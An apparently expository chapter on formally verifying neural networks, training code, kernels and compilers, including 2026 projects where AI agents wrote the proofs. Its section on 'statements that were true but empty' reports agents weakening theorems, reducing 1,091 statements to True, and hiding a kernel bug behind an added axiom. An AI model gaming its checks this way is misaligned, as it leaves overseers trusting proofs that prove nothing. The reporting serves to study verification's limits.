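Some properties of a network's behaviour are precise enough to prove for particular weights. The most studied is *robustness*, which means that the network's top choice for input x stays the same for every input within distance ε of x. For an agent, a slightly noisy observation would then not change its action.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used the program verifier Dafny to verify a program that certifies that a network's largest output stays the largest when the input moves by at most ε. For each pair of outputs, the certifier computes a number L such that their difference changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Each layer's matrix can stretch a distance by at most a certain factor, and the function max(0, y) between layers never stretches distances, so the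 certifier multiplies the layers' factors to get L. It then approves an output if the top value exceeds every other by more than εL. Suppose the outputs are 3, 7 and 6.2 and L is 2 for each pair. For ε = 0.3, the smallest lead, 0.8, exceeds 0.6, so the certifier approves the output. For ε = 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 1, so the certifier does not approve it.

An earlier, unverified certifier based on the same idea had bugs that an attacker could exploit. It approved any output whose values were all equal, for every ε. It also miscalculated L for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which hardly changes the function. The old certifier then reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at ε = 1.58. The researchers found a nearby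 image that changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

The verified certifier computes with exact fractions, but its theorem assumes that the network does too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that this assumption can fail in practice. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in a network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. Over the reals, the change has almost no effect, and L stays the same. In float32, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the cancellation leaves rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of the test images right, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered network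 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, there were 370 such images, or 7.9% of those approved. In unaltered networks, the search found no false certificates at the usual distances.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead:

lead > εL + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both terms use the dot-product bound, so they show what an error interval costs. The last column of this table gives the images or cases that the stricter check certified although the network's answer was wrong:

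| Test set | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, float32 | Certified in float32 but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 0.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 17.6% |

For CIFAR-10, comparing the float32 run with a more precise one tightens the bounds and raises the certified share to 33%. The method certifies nothing in the 16-bit format. The HIGGS row shows that robustness is weak evidence that an answer is right. In more than one case in six, the network gives a wrong answer that provably stays the same under small changes to the input.

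Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier that produced these results is an unverified Python program. Tobler's certifier has verified code, but its theorem is about idealised networks. TorchLean avoids some of these problems by having Lean check bounds that outside programs propose. On 30 digit-recognition problems, its best method inside Lean established robustness for 6. A stronger program on a GPU proposed bounds that would cover 13, but these count as proved only after Lean checks them.

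### What a proof about training code covers

Training changes the weights step by step. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

W′ = W − η · gradient

where η is the step size. A bug in the gradient code is hard to notice, since noisy data or a poor choice of model can make training stall in the same way.

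Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its gradient code correct. Certigrad handles models that make random choices while computing the loss, so one run yields only an estimate of the gradient. The theorem says that the estimate is unbiased:

average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average loss

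A small example from the paper shows how such a proof exposes a bug. A programmer wants the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness claim to 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false in general. The right-hand side is the correct derivative. In Certigrad itself, the proof revealed two errors in a short piece of code that stores results for reuse.

The theorem requires that the relevant derivatives and integrals exist, and Certigrad has a program that tries to prove this for a given model. Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts of calculus as axioms instead of deriving them. A single axiom missing a condition, such as x/x = 1 without x ≠ 0, would let Lean prove anything. The theorem is about real numbers, and they acknowledge that running the system with floating-point numbers "technically invalidates the specification". An unverified library does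 the matrix arithmetic. In their test, Certigrad took 7% longer than TensorFlow, a standard library, for each pass through the data.

TorchLean has a similar theorem, also over the reals, for backpropagation on any graph of supported operations. Backpropagation goes through the graph in reverse and adds up the contributions from each use of a value. For x · x, each use of x contributes x, and the sum is 2x. Code that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return x, and the proof would fail.

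*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* extends the chain towards running code. Lean generates the text of a whole training step from the same data structure that the theorems describe, which keeps the text consistent with the proof. The small program that prints the text and the compiler that translates it for the GPU are not proved correct, but the project tests them against independent implementations. For the digit classifier, the book also bounds the rounding error in each updated weight. It also proves that a training step lowers the loss if the gradient is accurate enough and the loss is smooth enough, but it proves the smoothness condition only for a linear classifier, which has a single layer.

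None of these theorems guarantees that the trained weights are good. Suppose the agent learns the reward in state B, which is 1, but a faulty sensor records it as 2. With one weight w, the loss (w − 2)²/2 and a step size of 0.5, training from w = 0 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. Every gradient is exact and every step lowers the loss, but the agent learns the same wrong reward as in the previous section, so its verified planner recommends "go" when staying is better.

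The theorems also don't restrict the initial weights. Tobler and colleagues warn that an attacker who chooses them can exploit the old certifier's bug even after the user has trained the network for robustness. The trained weights therefore need their own check, whatever has been proved about the training code. The speed of this check matters for an agent that keeps learning, because each update invalidates the old value of L. Computing the stretching factors of the CIFAR-10 network with exact fractions took tens of hours. Murray reduced this to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit floating-point numbers and tracking the rounding error. That is fast enough to check an occasional new version of the network, but not every training step.

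## Proof effort when AI agents write the proofs

CompCert took about 6 person-years, and seL4's original proof took 11. In 2026, besides the GPU kernel proofs in the previous section, AI agents wrote proofs about a complete operating system kernel and several compilers, each within days or months and under the direction of one or two people. A proof assistant checks every step no matter who wrote it, so people had to read the statements being proved but not the proofs themselves. Some of the most serious mistakes were in those statements.

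Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but needed a human "project manager". The 2026 projects kept this arrangement on a much larger scale.

### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a teaching kernel. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly are fewer than the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 of 2009, but it does several things that seL4's designers left out to make their proof feasible. It runs on several cores, takes interrupts while kernel code is running, and contains a file system and a disk driver that uses DMA. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with Claude Code. Apart from bug fixes and a few minor changes, they took the kernel as it was.

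Their theorem is about the compiled kernel, a file containing 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Each instruction is defined by the official model, which RISC-V International maintains in a language called Sail. The model breaks an instruction into smaller steps, such as looking up an address in the page tables or checking for an interrupt. The differences in C semantics that prevented the seL4 and CompCert proofs from being combined don't matter at this level, because converting an integer to a pointer is just arithmetic on a register.

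In exchange, the proof has to follow whatever the compiler did. One xv6 function finds a process's position in a table by dividing the distance δ between two addresses by 360, the size of an entry. GCC avoids the slow division instruction by computing

(δ / 8) · M mod 2⁶⁴, where M is the number with 45 · M mod 2⁶⁴ = 1

For δ = 720, the first step gives 90, which is 2 · 45. Multiplying by M then gives 2, the right position. This works only because δ is always a multiple of 360, so the proof needs that fact too.

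### Ownership of shared memory

Between any two steps of one core, the other cores and the devices may act, so there are too many possible orders to list. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which a proof may read or write a memory location only while it *owns* that location, and only one proof can own a location at a time.

Ownership of shared data passes through locks. Suppose that a lock at address l protects the agent's array q. The lock's invariant, which holds at every instant, is:

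(l contains 0, and the lock owns q) or (l contains 1)

To take the lock, a core uses a single instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, ownership of q moves from the lock to the core's proof, which can then treat q as if nothing else were running. To release the lock, the core writes 0 to l, and its proof must return ownership of q to the lock. If inference and planning both follow this rule, the planner can never read a half-filled array.

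Specifications of kernel functions also take an unusual form, because a processor never finishes. It keeps fetching instructions, and an interrupt can send it elsewhere at any moment. The specification of the function that takes a lock is therefore roughly:

safe to continue from the return address, owning q ⟹ safe to start the function

The caller proves the left side. For the whole kernel, the resulting claim is that the machine can safely run forever from the first instruction after power-on.

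### The top-level theorem and its trusted base

An earlier section gave the simplest case of the top-level theorem, in which a user types "echo hello world". The full theorem covers seven user programs, output to files, pipes between programs, and power failures. For example, if a user types `echo again > f`, restarts the machine and types `cat f | grep a`, the console can show only "again" or one of the listed errors.

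Some commands suspend or end the guarantee about the console. The command `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program that the kernel prevents from opening or deleting files. Such a program could still print a fake shell prompt, so the theorem doesn't restrict the console until the next restart. The command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell itself, and a restart doesn't restore the guarantee. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the kernel's own invariants still hold in both cases.

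The trusted computing base consists of:

- the Sail model of the processor and its translation into Rocq;
- Rocq's proof checker and the command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on;
- a Python script that turns the compiled kernel into Rocq data;
- a model of shared memory, devices and power failures, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich supplied.

The list does not include the compiler, assembler or linker. It also omits the boot code, the handwritten assembly and the management of cached address translations, all of which seL4's theorems assume to be correct.

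In other respects the theorem is weaker than seL4's. It would still hold if the kernel hung, whereas seL4's proof shows that every system call terminates. It also has no counterpart to seL4's confidentiality theorem, so one process might learn another's secrets. The kernel can still halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as table entries for open files. The memory model assumes that each core's writes become visible in order, so the theorem does not apply to RISC-V processors that reorder writes.

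### Bugs that the proof exposed

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`. Some were ordinary mistakes. For example, a file could acquire so many names that the counter tracking them became negative, and deleting one of the names then crashed the kernel. Others could not show up in the emulator the developers had used to test xv6. For instance, after the kernel loaded a new program, a core could run an earlier program's instructions that were still in its cache. The emulator's instruction cache never goes stale like this, but tests on a real RISC-V board showed that the board's cache does.

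Another bug appeared only when two finished proofs had to be combined. Kernel messages and user programs write to the same serial port, and each path had its own proof and lock. Both proofs assumed ownership of the port's output buffer, so Rocq could not combine them. At run time, the two paths could together overflow the buffer.

Two more bugs were in the trusted computing base. One was in the Sail model. When a core marks a page as used, it writes the page-table entry back to memory. The model did this without checking that the entry was still valid, so one core could restore an entry that another had just deleted. The model's developers agreed this was an error. The other bug was in the tool that translates the Sail model into Lean. The Lean code it produced evaluated both halves of "A and B" even when A was false, which mattered whenever evaluating B changed the machine's state.

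### 102 days and 6,058 prompts

The project took 102 days, including building its framework, MachCSL. That would be about 0.6 person-years if both researchers had worked on nothing else. They typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words. They used most of them to request something like the proof of one function, and the long ones to prescribe or reject an abstraction. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, in up to eight sessions at once. These counts omit about 9% of the sessions, whose records Claude Code had deleted.

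The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented machines for checking the proofs. That price is a poor measure of the computing power used, because a subscription has a flat fee. The agents read 174 billion tokens, almost all of them repeated text that the provider had cached, and wrote 235 million.

The xv6 development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of them, and agents wrote the rest, about 190 lines for each line of kernel source. The 2009 seL4 proof had about 27 lines for each of the 7,500 lines of C it covered. The xv6 total includes the user programs and rules for every instruction. The agents also spelled out many steps that a human author would leave to automatic search, because the explicit versions are faster to check. An agent later ported the whole development to Lean, where the proof is about half as long and takes a fifth of the time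 to check.

Proofs about machine code break easily because almost any change to the source moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the C code changed a specification while most addresses moved.

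Those 35 minutes are not directly comparable to the person-year that seL4's developers needed to re-verify the kernel after adding a new kind of capability. That change broke invariants throughout the kernel, whereas most xv6 proof updates were mechanical repairs that a proof about C code would not require. The 35-minute figure does show that a proof about a compiled program can keep up with frequent releases.

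### CompCert in Lean

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. One researcher directed OpenAI's coding agents for about six weeks to produce it. The port has the same scope as the original, except that it supports only x86-64 processors. It has 391,963 lines, compared with 149,038 in the corresponding Rocq files.

The agents first translated definitions and theorem statements, in 166 units that they could work on in parallel. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals. After that, automatic runs completed all but 471 of the 4,908 proofs, and the researcher opened separate sessions for the files that contained the rest.

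Wang and colleagues classified the researcher's 1,071 messages. The researcher organised the work in 951 of them, reviewed or discussed technical points in 117, and proposed a technical solution in only three. An agent corrected one of those three solutions.

The agents had a complete Rocq proof to work from, but they could not translate it line by line. For example, CompCert represents the events of an endless run as an infinite list, a data type Lean does not have. The agents instead used a function from positions to events and rebuilt the proofs about endless runs around it.

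Wang and colleagues next gave an agent running GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without losing the correctness theorem. The agent worked on the Lean version and added loop unrolling, path splitting and instruction scheduling, each with a proof. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, which does not optimise loops. GCC's code took 20% less. The improved Lean compiler takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program. A similar attempt on the Rocq version gained 2.3%. With only one attempt per version, this is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better.

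### A new compiler and a single pass

Unlike the port, the Axon compiler had no existing design to follow. Rinard (2026) reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* that Claude Code wrote the source language, compiler, processor model and proofs in 34 days. The language resembles an early Fortran, with variables, loops and one-dimensional arrays but no procedures, so the compiler is much smaller than CompCert. Axon has 38,188 lines of Lean, 30,997 of them for theorems.

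Agents had to prove the basic translation to 64-bit Arm assembly correct only once. Each optimisation produces a certificate that relates the old program to the new one, and a verified checker examines it. If the check fails, the compiler discards the optimisation. Because the optimisations have no proofs of their own, the agent could replace the register allocation heuristic within minutes, and some programs then ran up to 1.85 times as fast. There is also a theorem that every well-formed program compiles, a guarantee that Leroy's definition of a verified compiler does not require.

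The closest comparison between human and agent effort comes from CertiRocq, formerly CertiCoq, a verified compiler for the programming language inside Rocq. It can begin by naming every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how Claude Code proved this pass correct with guidance from a human who wrote none of the proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof has 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. A comparable proof for a related pass had taken several months by hand, but the agent used that older proof as a template and so did not have to repeat some of the work.

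### From an application to a chip design

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, attempted more layers than any of the other projects. Hickey directed five long-running agents for five weeks. Most of that time went into number theory, and the stack took seven days. The stack includes a compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor and a network switch.

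Lean checked the proofs about the compiler and the task switcher, as well as the generation of some circuit blocks from their specifications. SAT solvers compared the generated blocks with the Verilog text, and the Verilog with the resulting network of gates. But agents wrote most of the circuit, including the RISC-V core, directly in Verilog. Of the 902 one-bit storage cells in the first submitted design, 288 came from the Lean-generated blocks and 614 from the agents' Verilog. A SAT comparison can show that the gates match the agents' Verilog, but it can't detect mistakes in the Verilog itself.

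No single theorem links Hickey's applications to the chip, whereas one theorem links CakeML programs to the Verilog of the Silver processor they run on. Hickey states how each link is checked, so readers can see where the proof chain stops. The chip doesn't exist yet, and delivery is expected in May 2027.

### A fair comparison with the older projects

| Project | People | Time | Lines of Rocq or Lean | What existed beforehand |
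|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 2 | 102 days | 1,597,440 | The kernel, the processor model and a general separation logic |
| CompCert in Lean | 1 | About 6 weeks | 391,963 | A complete proof in Rocq |
| Axon | 1 | 34 days | 38,188 | Published techniques |
| CertiRocq pass | 1 | About 96 hours | 7,800 | A human proof of a related pass |
| Hickey's stack | 1 | 7 days | About 22,000 | Lean's mathematics library |

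The older projects had to develop many of the methods and tools that these five reused. The best comparison for xv6 is therefore an estimate by seL4's developers that a similar new kernel would need 6 person-years of proof once the tools existed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed at most a tenth of that, including the time to build a new framework. Their proof covers several cores, a file system and machine code, but not termination or confidentiality. The factor of ten is therefore rough, but the differences between the two sets of properties seem too small to explain it.

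The port of CompCert does not support such a ratio, because it reused what had taken person-years to find for CompCert: a workable memory model, a suitable series of intermediate languages and the right simulation relations.

The people in charge were also unusually well prepared. Kaashoek helped write xv6, and both researchers had worked on verified file systems for years. Hickey had built a proof assistant. None of these reports shows how long a competent programmer without such experience would take.

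Even within one project, estimates of how much verification adds to the cost of development can be unstable. Hickey once calculated a figure, then withdrew it the same day because another run had changed it by a factor of 52.

### Abstractions and concurrency

Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but much worse at finding the concepts in which to state the specification. When agents first specified xv6's file system, they described each function by its effect on raw disk blocks. The specifications were long and fragile, and the proofs stalled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then made the agents introduce files, directories and a directory tree as abstract objects, after which the agents could finish the proofs.

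A similar problem arose with power failures. The agents' approach required a proof for every system call that the disk would be consistent if power failed after any of the call's writes. The researchers instead confined this reasoning to the log, which groups writes together. The log's proof now shows that each group reaches the disk completely or not at all, so proofs about the rest of the file system can ignore partial writes.

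For concurrent code, people had to decide which lock or function owned which data. Rocq rejects an inconsistent division of ownership, but its error messages don't provide a better one.

An agent with an unsuitable design seldom reconsidered it. It kept adding lemmas and special cases, sometimes for days, until the researchers discarded the work and stated the goal more precisely. Three parts of the xv6 proof needed three attempts each. In another case, an agent spent about two days revising a design for the cache of disk blocks. Two other agents then critiqued the design in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the first agent completed the proof in about two more.

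Changing a specification also remained slow. To prove the theorem about "echo hello world", the researchers had to strengthen many system-call specifications. They found the gaps one at a time, and each fix took about an hour because other proofs depended on the old version.

The CompCert port had almost none of these problems, probably because CompCert already had its abstractions. The port's researcher contributed three technical suggestions in six weeks, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design abstractions throughout. An agent's planning or training code would be closer to xv6 in this respect, since few parts of that code have an existing proof to copy.

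### Statements that were true but empty

A proof assistant cannot check whether a statement is the one people wanted, and an agent that struggles with a proof may choose an easier statement. Rinard's agent sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of a proof as "sorry" with a justification. In xv6, an agent could not prove a file-allocation function correct because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem.

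Mechanical checks can find a "sorry" or a new axiom. They cannot find a weak statement. During the CompCert port, the first review discovered that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`. For the function `best`, the same mistake would look like this, with the intended theorem first:

```
theorem best_correct :
  for all q and n ≥ 1, best q n is the index of a maximum of q

theorem best_correct : True
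```

Lean accepts a one-word proof of the second version, and the files had all compiled without errors.

The empty theorem in xv6 was meant to show crash safety, which means that the file system stays consistent if power fails at any moment. But its formal version assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk image, so nothing that happened before a power failure could affect the disk afterwards, and even a file system that destroyed every file would have satisfied the theorem.

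An agent had recorded the flaw in a design document, among many minor details, and the researchers had not read that far. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to archive the documents of all completed tasks and it replied that one task was unfinished. They then replaced the assumption with the actual state of the disk at the moment of failure.

Such a mistake is easier to catch in an intermediate theorem than in the final one. If an intermediate theorem is too weak, the next proof usually fails for lack of information, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked their function specifications less carefully than the final theorem. No later proof uses the final theorem, which means only a reader can notice that it is too weak. The CompCert port needed a wider review because its purpose was to let other projects use the intermediate definitions and theorems too.

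Statements that are too strong cause less trouble, because nobody can prove them. One translated theorem about floating-point formats had lost the assumption that the precision is smaller than the largest exponent, e. It stated that a number below 2ᵉ fits the format. Agents found a counterexample with precision 2 and e = 1. The number 1 is below 2¹, but its exponent is 0, and the format allows an exponent of at most 1 − 2 = −1. This error had survived eleven rounds of review and surfaced only when an agent tried to prove the theorem, which would not have exposed a statement that was too weak.

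### Doubts about the word "verified"

Rinard wrote that the proofs had removed any need to examine the verified code. In *Paper*, a post to a compilers newsgroup, Levine (2026) called the idea that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive". Rinard's own report supports this objection. Axon's register allocator used register x18, which Apple's operating system reserves. An ordinary test caught the error, which a proof could easily have missed because the processor model describes the hardware and not the operating system's conventions.

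Another gap in Axon is that its processor model rounds twice when computing a fused multiply-add, whereas the real instruction rounds once. A compiled program can therefore print a different number from the one the theorem allows. Rinard discloses this and says that the review of the unverified parts, including the definitions of the source language and the processor, was only a quick scan.

The xv6 project responds to such doubts by limiting how much people must read. The statement of the console theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines for the processor. Of the 4,627, only 1,591 describe the permitted output, and most of the others describe memory and devices. That is a lot for one person to read, but it is less than 2% of the whole development, and other people already use and examine the processor model.

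Hickey has agents derive simpler statements from ones that are hard to read. If S is the full specification and S′ a simpler consequence, Lean checks that S implies S′. For `best`, S′ could be that the values (3, 7, 7, 2) lead to action 1 or 2. A reader who understands only S′ may underestimate what the proof establishes but cannot overestimate it. Checking for several such consequences would also have caught a specification reduced to `True`, since `True` implies none of them.

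The CompCert port can be tested against the original compiler. On 18,807 programs, both compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages, and when Wang and colleagues deliberately broke a stage, the comparison always detected it. But such tests only cover code that runs. Checking that a Lean theorem means the same as its Rocq counterpart was left to reviews, which agents also carried out.

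A hardware model must itself be tested. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on an emulator, and also ran the applicable ones on a RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They then tried to prove in Rocq that the model allows each observed result. Many of the 35 discrepancies they found were harmless, such as different starting values in a register. But the model had assumed that the disk carries out requests in the order it receives them. The original proof was valid under that assumption, which does not hold for the emulator's disk. Correcting this meant changing the model, the driver's invariant and the proofs that depended on it.

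## What the top specification of an agent could say

AI agents can now write most of a proof, but people still have to decide what the top-level theorem should state. That choice was fairly easy for the existing chains. CompCert's theorem refers to the semantics of C, seL4's to the effect of each system call, and xv6's to the text that can appear on a console. These theorems describe only what a program or machine does, not its effects in the world.

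The top specification of an agent could require only that the code correctly execute a stated algorithm. It could also require the algorithm to learn well, expressed as a bound on regret. The most ambitious option is a claim about the world, such as a limit on the probability that the agent causes a certain harm.

### Correct execution of a stated algorithm

Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. A deterministic learning algorithm is a function π that gives the next action for each history. The least ambitious specification is then:

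code(h) = π(h) for every history h

The earlier sections' proofs about planning, inference and training code could supply parts of such a theorem. The theorem needs no assumption about the environment because it holds for every sequence of observations, including false ones.

For the same reason, the equation can hold even when π is a bad algorithm, such as one that always returns action 0. For an agent built on a large language model, π also includes billions of weights, and nobody can read them and tell what the agent will do.

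### Properties that survive refinement

Suppose a team has proved that the code C refines a specification A, and later proves something else about A. Whether the new result also holds for C depends on its form. If it concerns single runs, it amounts to a set P of acceptable runs, and it carries over:

Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(A) and Beh(A) ⊆ P, therefore Beh(C) ⊆ P

"The agent never sends a payment without a confirmation" is a safety property of this kind. Liveness properties such as "the agent answers every request" also carry over, provided that the behaviours are complete runs and the specification A has the property. A specification that allows no response, like the one for xv6's console, does not have this property.

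Confidentiality can be lost. Let A be a program that holds a secret bit and may output either bit, whatever the secret is. An observer who sees the output learns nothing. Let C output the secret itself. Each of C's runs is one that A allows, so C refines A:

| Secret bit | Outputs that A allows | Output of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

An agent could leak information this way when two actions have the same value, because the specification of `best` allows either one. A program could pick the first if the user has a certain illness and the second otherwise. It would still satisfy the specification, and anyone watching the agent's actions could learn whether the user has the illness.

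Under seL4's confidentiality theorem, two runs that look the same to an observer at the start must also look the same at the end. If the specification A meets this condition, so does any implementation C that refines it, because every run of C is also a run of A. The specification "output any bit" doesn't meet it, because two runs can start alike and end with different bits. seL4's original scheduler specification had the same defect, which the developers fixed by writing a deterministic version. The specification of `best` can be fixed in the same way by requiring the *first* maximum.

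The same issue will probably come up in software that serves language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. One concern is that isolation could break down between customers whose queries share a graphics processor. A specification would naturally leave open which queries the server processes together. That choice can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so the last digits of an answer. If the choice also depends on another customer's data, an implementation can satisfy the specification and still leak information about that data.

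### A bound on regret

A regret bound is a claim about averages over many possible runs. Suppose that an agent acts T times and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. Write E(π, μ) for the expected total reward when policy π acts in environment μ. The regret of π is

Reg(π, μ) = [max over π′ in Π of E(π′, μ)] − E(π, μ)

where Π is the set of policies that serve as the comparison. In the strictest version, Π contains every policy. The specification is then:

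Reg(π, μ) ≤ B(T) for every environment μ in H

H is the *hypothesis class*, the set of environments for which the bound is supposed to hold. A useful B(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

In a guessing game with 10,000 rounds, one of two actions earns 1 each round and the other earns 0, and the agent finds out which only after choosing. Suppose Π contains just two policies, one that always chooses action 0 and one that always chooses action 1. If the agent is deterministic, an opponent who knows its program can always assign the reward to the action the agent won't choose. The agent then earns nothing, while one of the two fixed policies earns at least 5,000.

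Hedge, an algorithm from the 1990s, avoids this by choosing at random. It picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(ηGₐ), where Gₐ is the total that a would have earned so far and η is a constant. If η = √(8 ln 2 / T), which is about 0.0235 here, the regret is at most

√(T · ln 2 / 2) ≈ 59

for every sequence of payments, as long as the opponent cannot predict the random choices.

Ordinary refinement does not preserve this bound. Hedge always gives both actions some chance, so every possible sequence of choices is one of its behaviours. A program that always picks action 0 therefore refines Hedge, yet its regret is 10,000 if action 1 always pays. Inclusion of behaviours ignores how probable each run is. (A deterministic learner in a random environment doesn't have this problem. If code and algorithm respond identically to every history, each run has the same probability under both.)

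### Carrying the bound down to code

The solution is to treat the random bits as one more input, ω, and to prove

code(h, ω) = π(h, ω) for every h and ω

This is an ordinary refinement proof. If ω also has the distribution assumed in the algorithm's analysis, then every run is as probable for the code as for the algorithm, so they have the same regret.

Real code will fall short of this in measurable ways. Let δ be the largest probability, in any one round, that rounding changes the agent's choice. Let ε be the probability that the program misses a deadline or runs out of memory at some point in the T rounds. Then:

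Reg(code, μ) ≤ B(T) + δ · T(T + 1)/2 + ε · T

The middle term allows for a changed choice that affects later rounds. If the first changed choice comes in round t, the agent may lose up to 1 in that round and in each of the T − t that follow. For T = 10,000, a δ of 2⁻³² adds about 0.01 to the bound, but a δ of one in a million adds 50. In the guessing game, a changed choice affects only the round in which it happens, so δT would be enough.

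Floating-point arithmetic can also cause larger failures. Suppose that action 1 gives a reward in every round and that a program computes Hedge's weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. After about 3,768 rounds, the weight of action 1 exceeds the largest finite number and becomes infinity. The program divides this weight by the sum of both weights to get the probability of action 1, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. If the program picks action 1 when a random number is less than this probability, the test is always false. The program therefore picks action 0 in the remaining 6,200 or so rounds and gets no reward, although the bound for the ideal algorithm was 59. Subtracting the larger exponent from both exponents first, as FlashAttention does, prevents the overflow.

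Most programs compute their random numbers from a short seed. An opponent who learns the seed can predict every choice, and the regret is again at least 5,000, even though every step of the refinement proof is correct. The theorem therefore requires either a physical source of randomness, or a secret seed and the cryptographic assumption that no feasible computation can tell the numbers from random ones.

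Time and memory need separate proofs, since neither CompCert's theorem nor CakeML's limits ε. A learner that stores every observation also needs more memory as T grows, so on a real machine its bound can hold only up to some T.

### Assumptions about hardware and about the environment

Like the other theorems, a regret bound depends on a processor model. It also depends on the assumption that the real environment belongs to H. People can test the processor model fairly well because a manual defines what the chip should do and they can restart the chip as often as they like. Such tests exposed the wrong assumption about disk requests in xv6's proof.

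An agent's environment has no manual and usually no restart. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors in the first round. In environment μ₁, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the right door to 0 forever, and in μ₂ it is the other way round. If the agent goes left with probability p, then

Reg(π, μ₁) = (1 − p)T and Reg(π, μ₂) = pT

At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm has a useful bound for a class that contains both environments. To get such a bound, a theorist has to exclude irreversible mistakes of this kind or assume that the agent has some advance warning. The agent can discover that the assumption was wrong only after it has gone through the door.

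A more general difficulty is that the real environment is almost certainly not in H if H contains only models that the agent can store and run. The real environment includes people, their computers, and the machine the agent runs on, and the agent cannot store an exact model of all that.

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann proposes run-time monitoring as an additional defence. Ammann directs the programme of the same name at ARIA, a British government research agency. A monitor checks whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and reports anomalies. If the model gives each reading a 1% chance of a sensor fault and ten of the next hundred readings are faulty, the model is almost certainly wrong. Monitoring helps when errors become visible before they do damage, so it would not help in the example of the doors.

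### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Vanessa Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda* is a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for learning agents. Part of it tries to weaken the assumption that the agent's class contains an exact model. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set Θ of environments that share some regularity. Everything else about them may differ. The value of Θ is the reward that a policy can guarantee across the whole set:

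V(Θ) = max over π of [min over μ in Θ of E(π, μ)]

If the real environment belongs to some Θ in the class, the agent should earn at least V(Θ) − B(T). Suppose one job pays 0.6 per round on average, and another pays whatever some unpredictable people decide. Let Θ be the set of all environments in which the first job pays that average. Then V(Θ) is 0.6T, and the agent can come close to earning it without modeling the people.

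The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. If the second job always pays 0.9, the theorem still guarantees only about 0.6, unless another hypothesis in the class describes that job correctly. With the two doors, a Θ that contains both environments has the value T/2, so the theorem guarantees no more than the agent could get by tossing a coin. In other work, Kosoy lets the agent consult an adviser and instead assumes that the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes.

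In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds of this kind for problems in which actions have no lasting effects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Kosoy's project among the theory projects it funds. None of the verified stacks in the earlier sections has a regret bound as its top specification.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Regret measures reward, and a high reward can go together with serious harm if the reward leaves the harm out. Some researchers therefore want theorems about harm itself. Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is:

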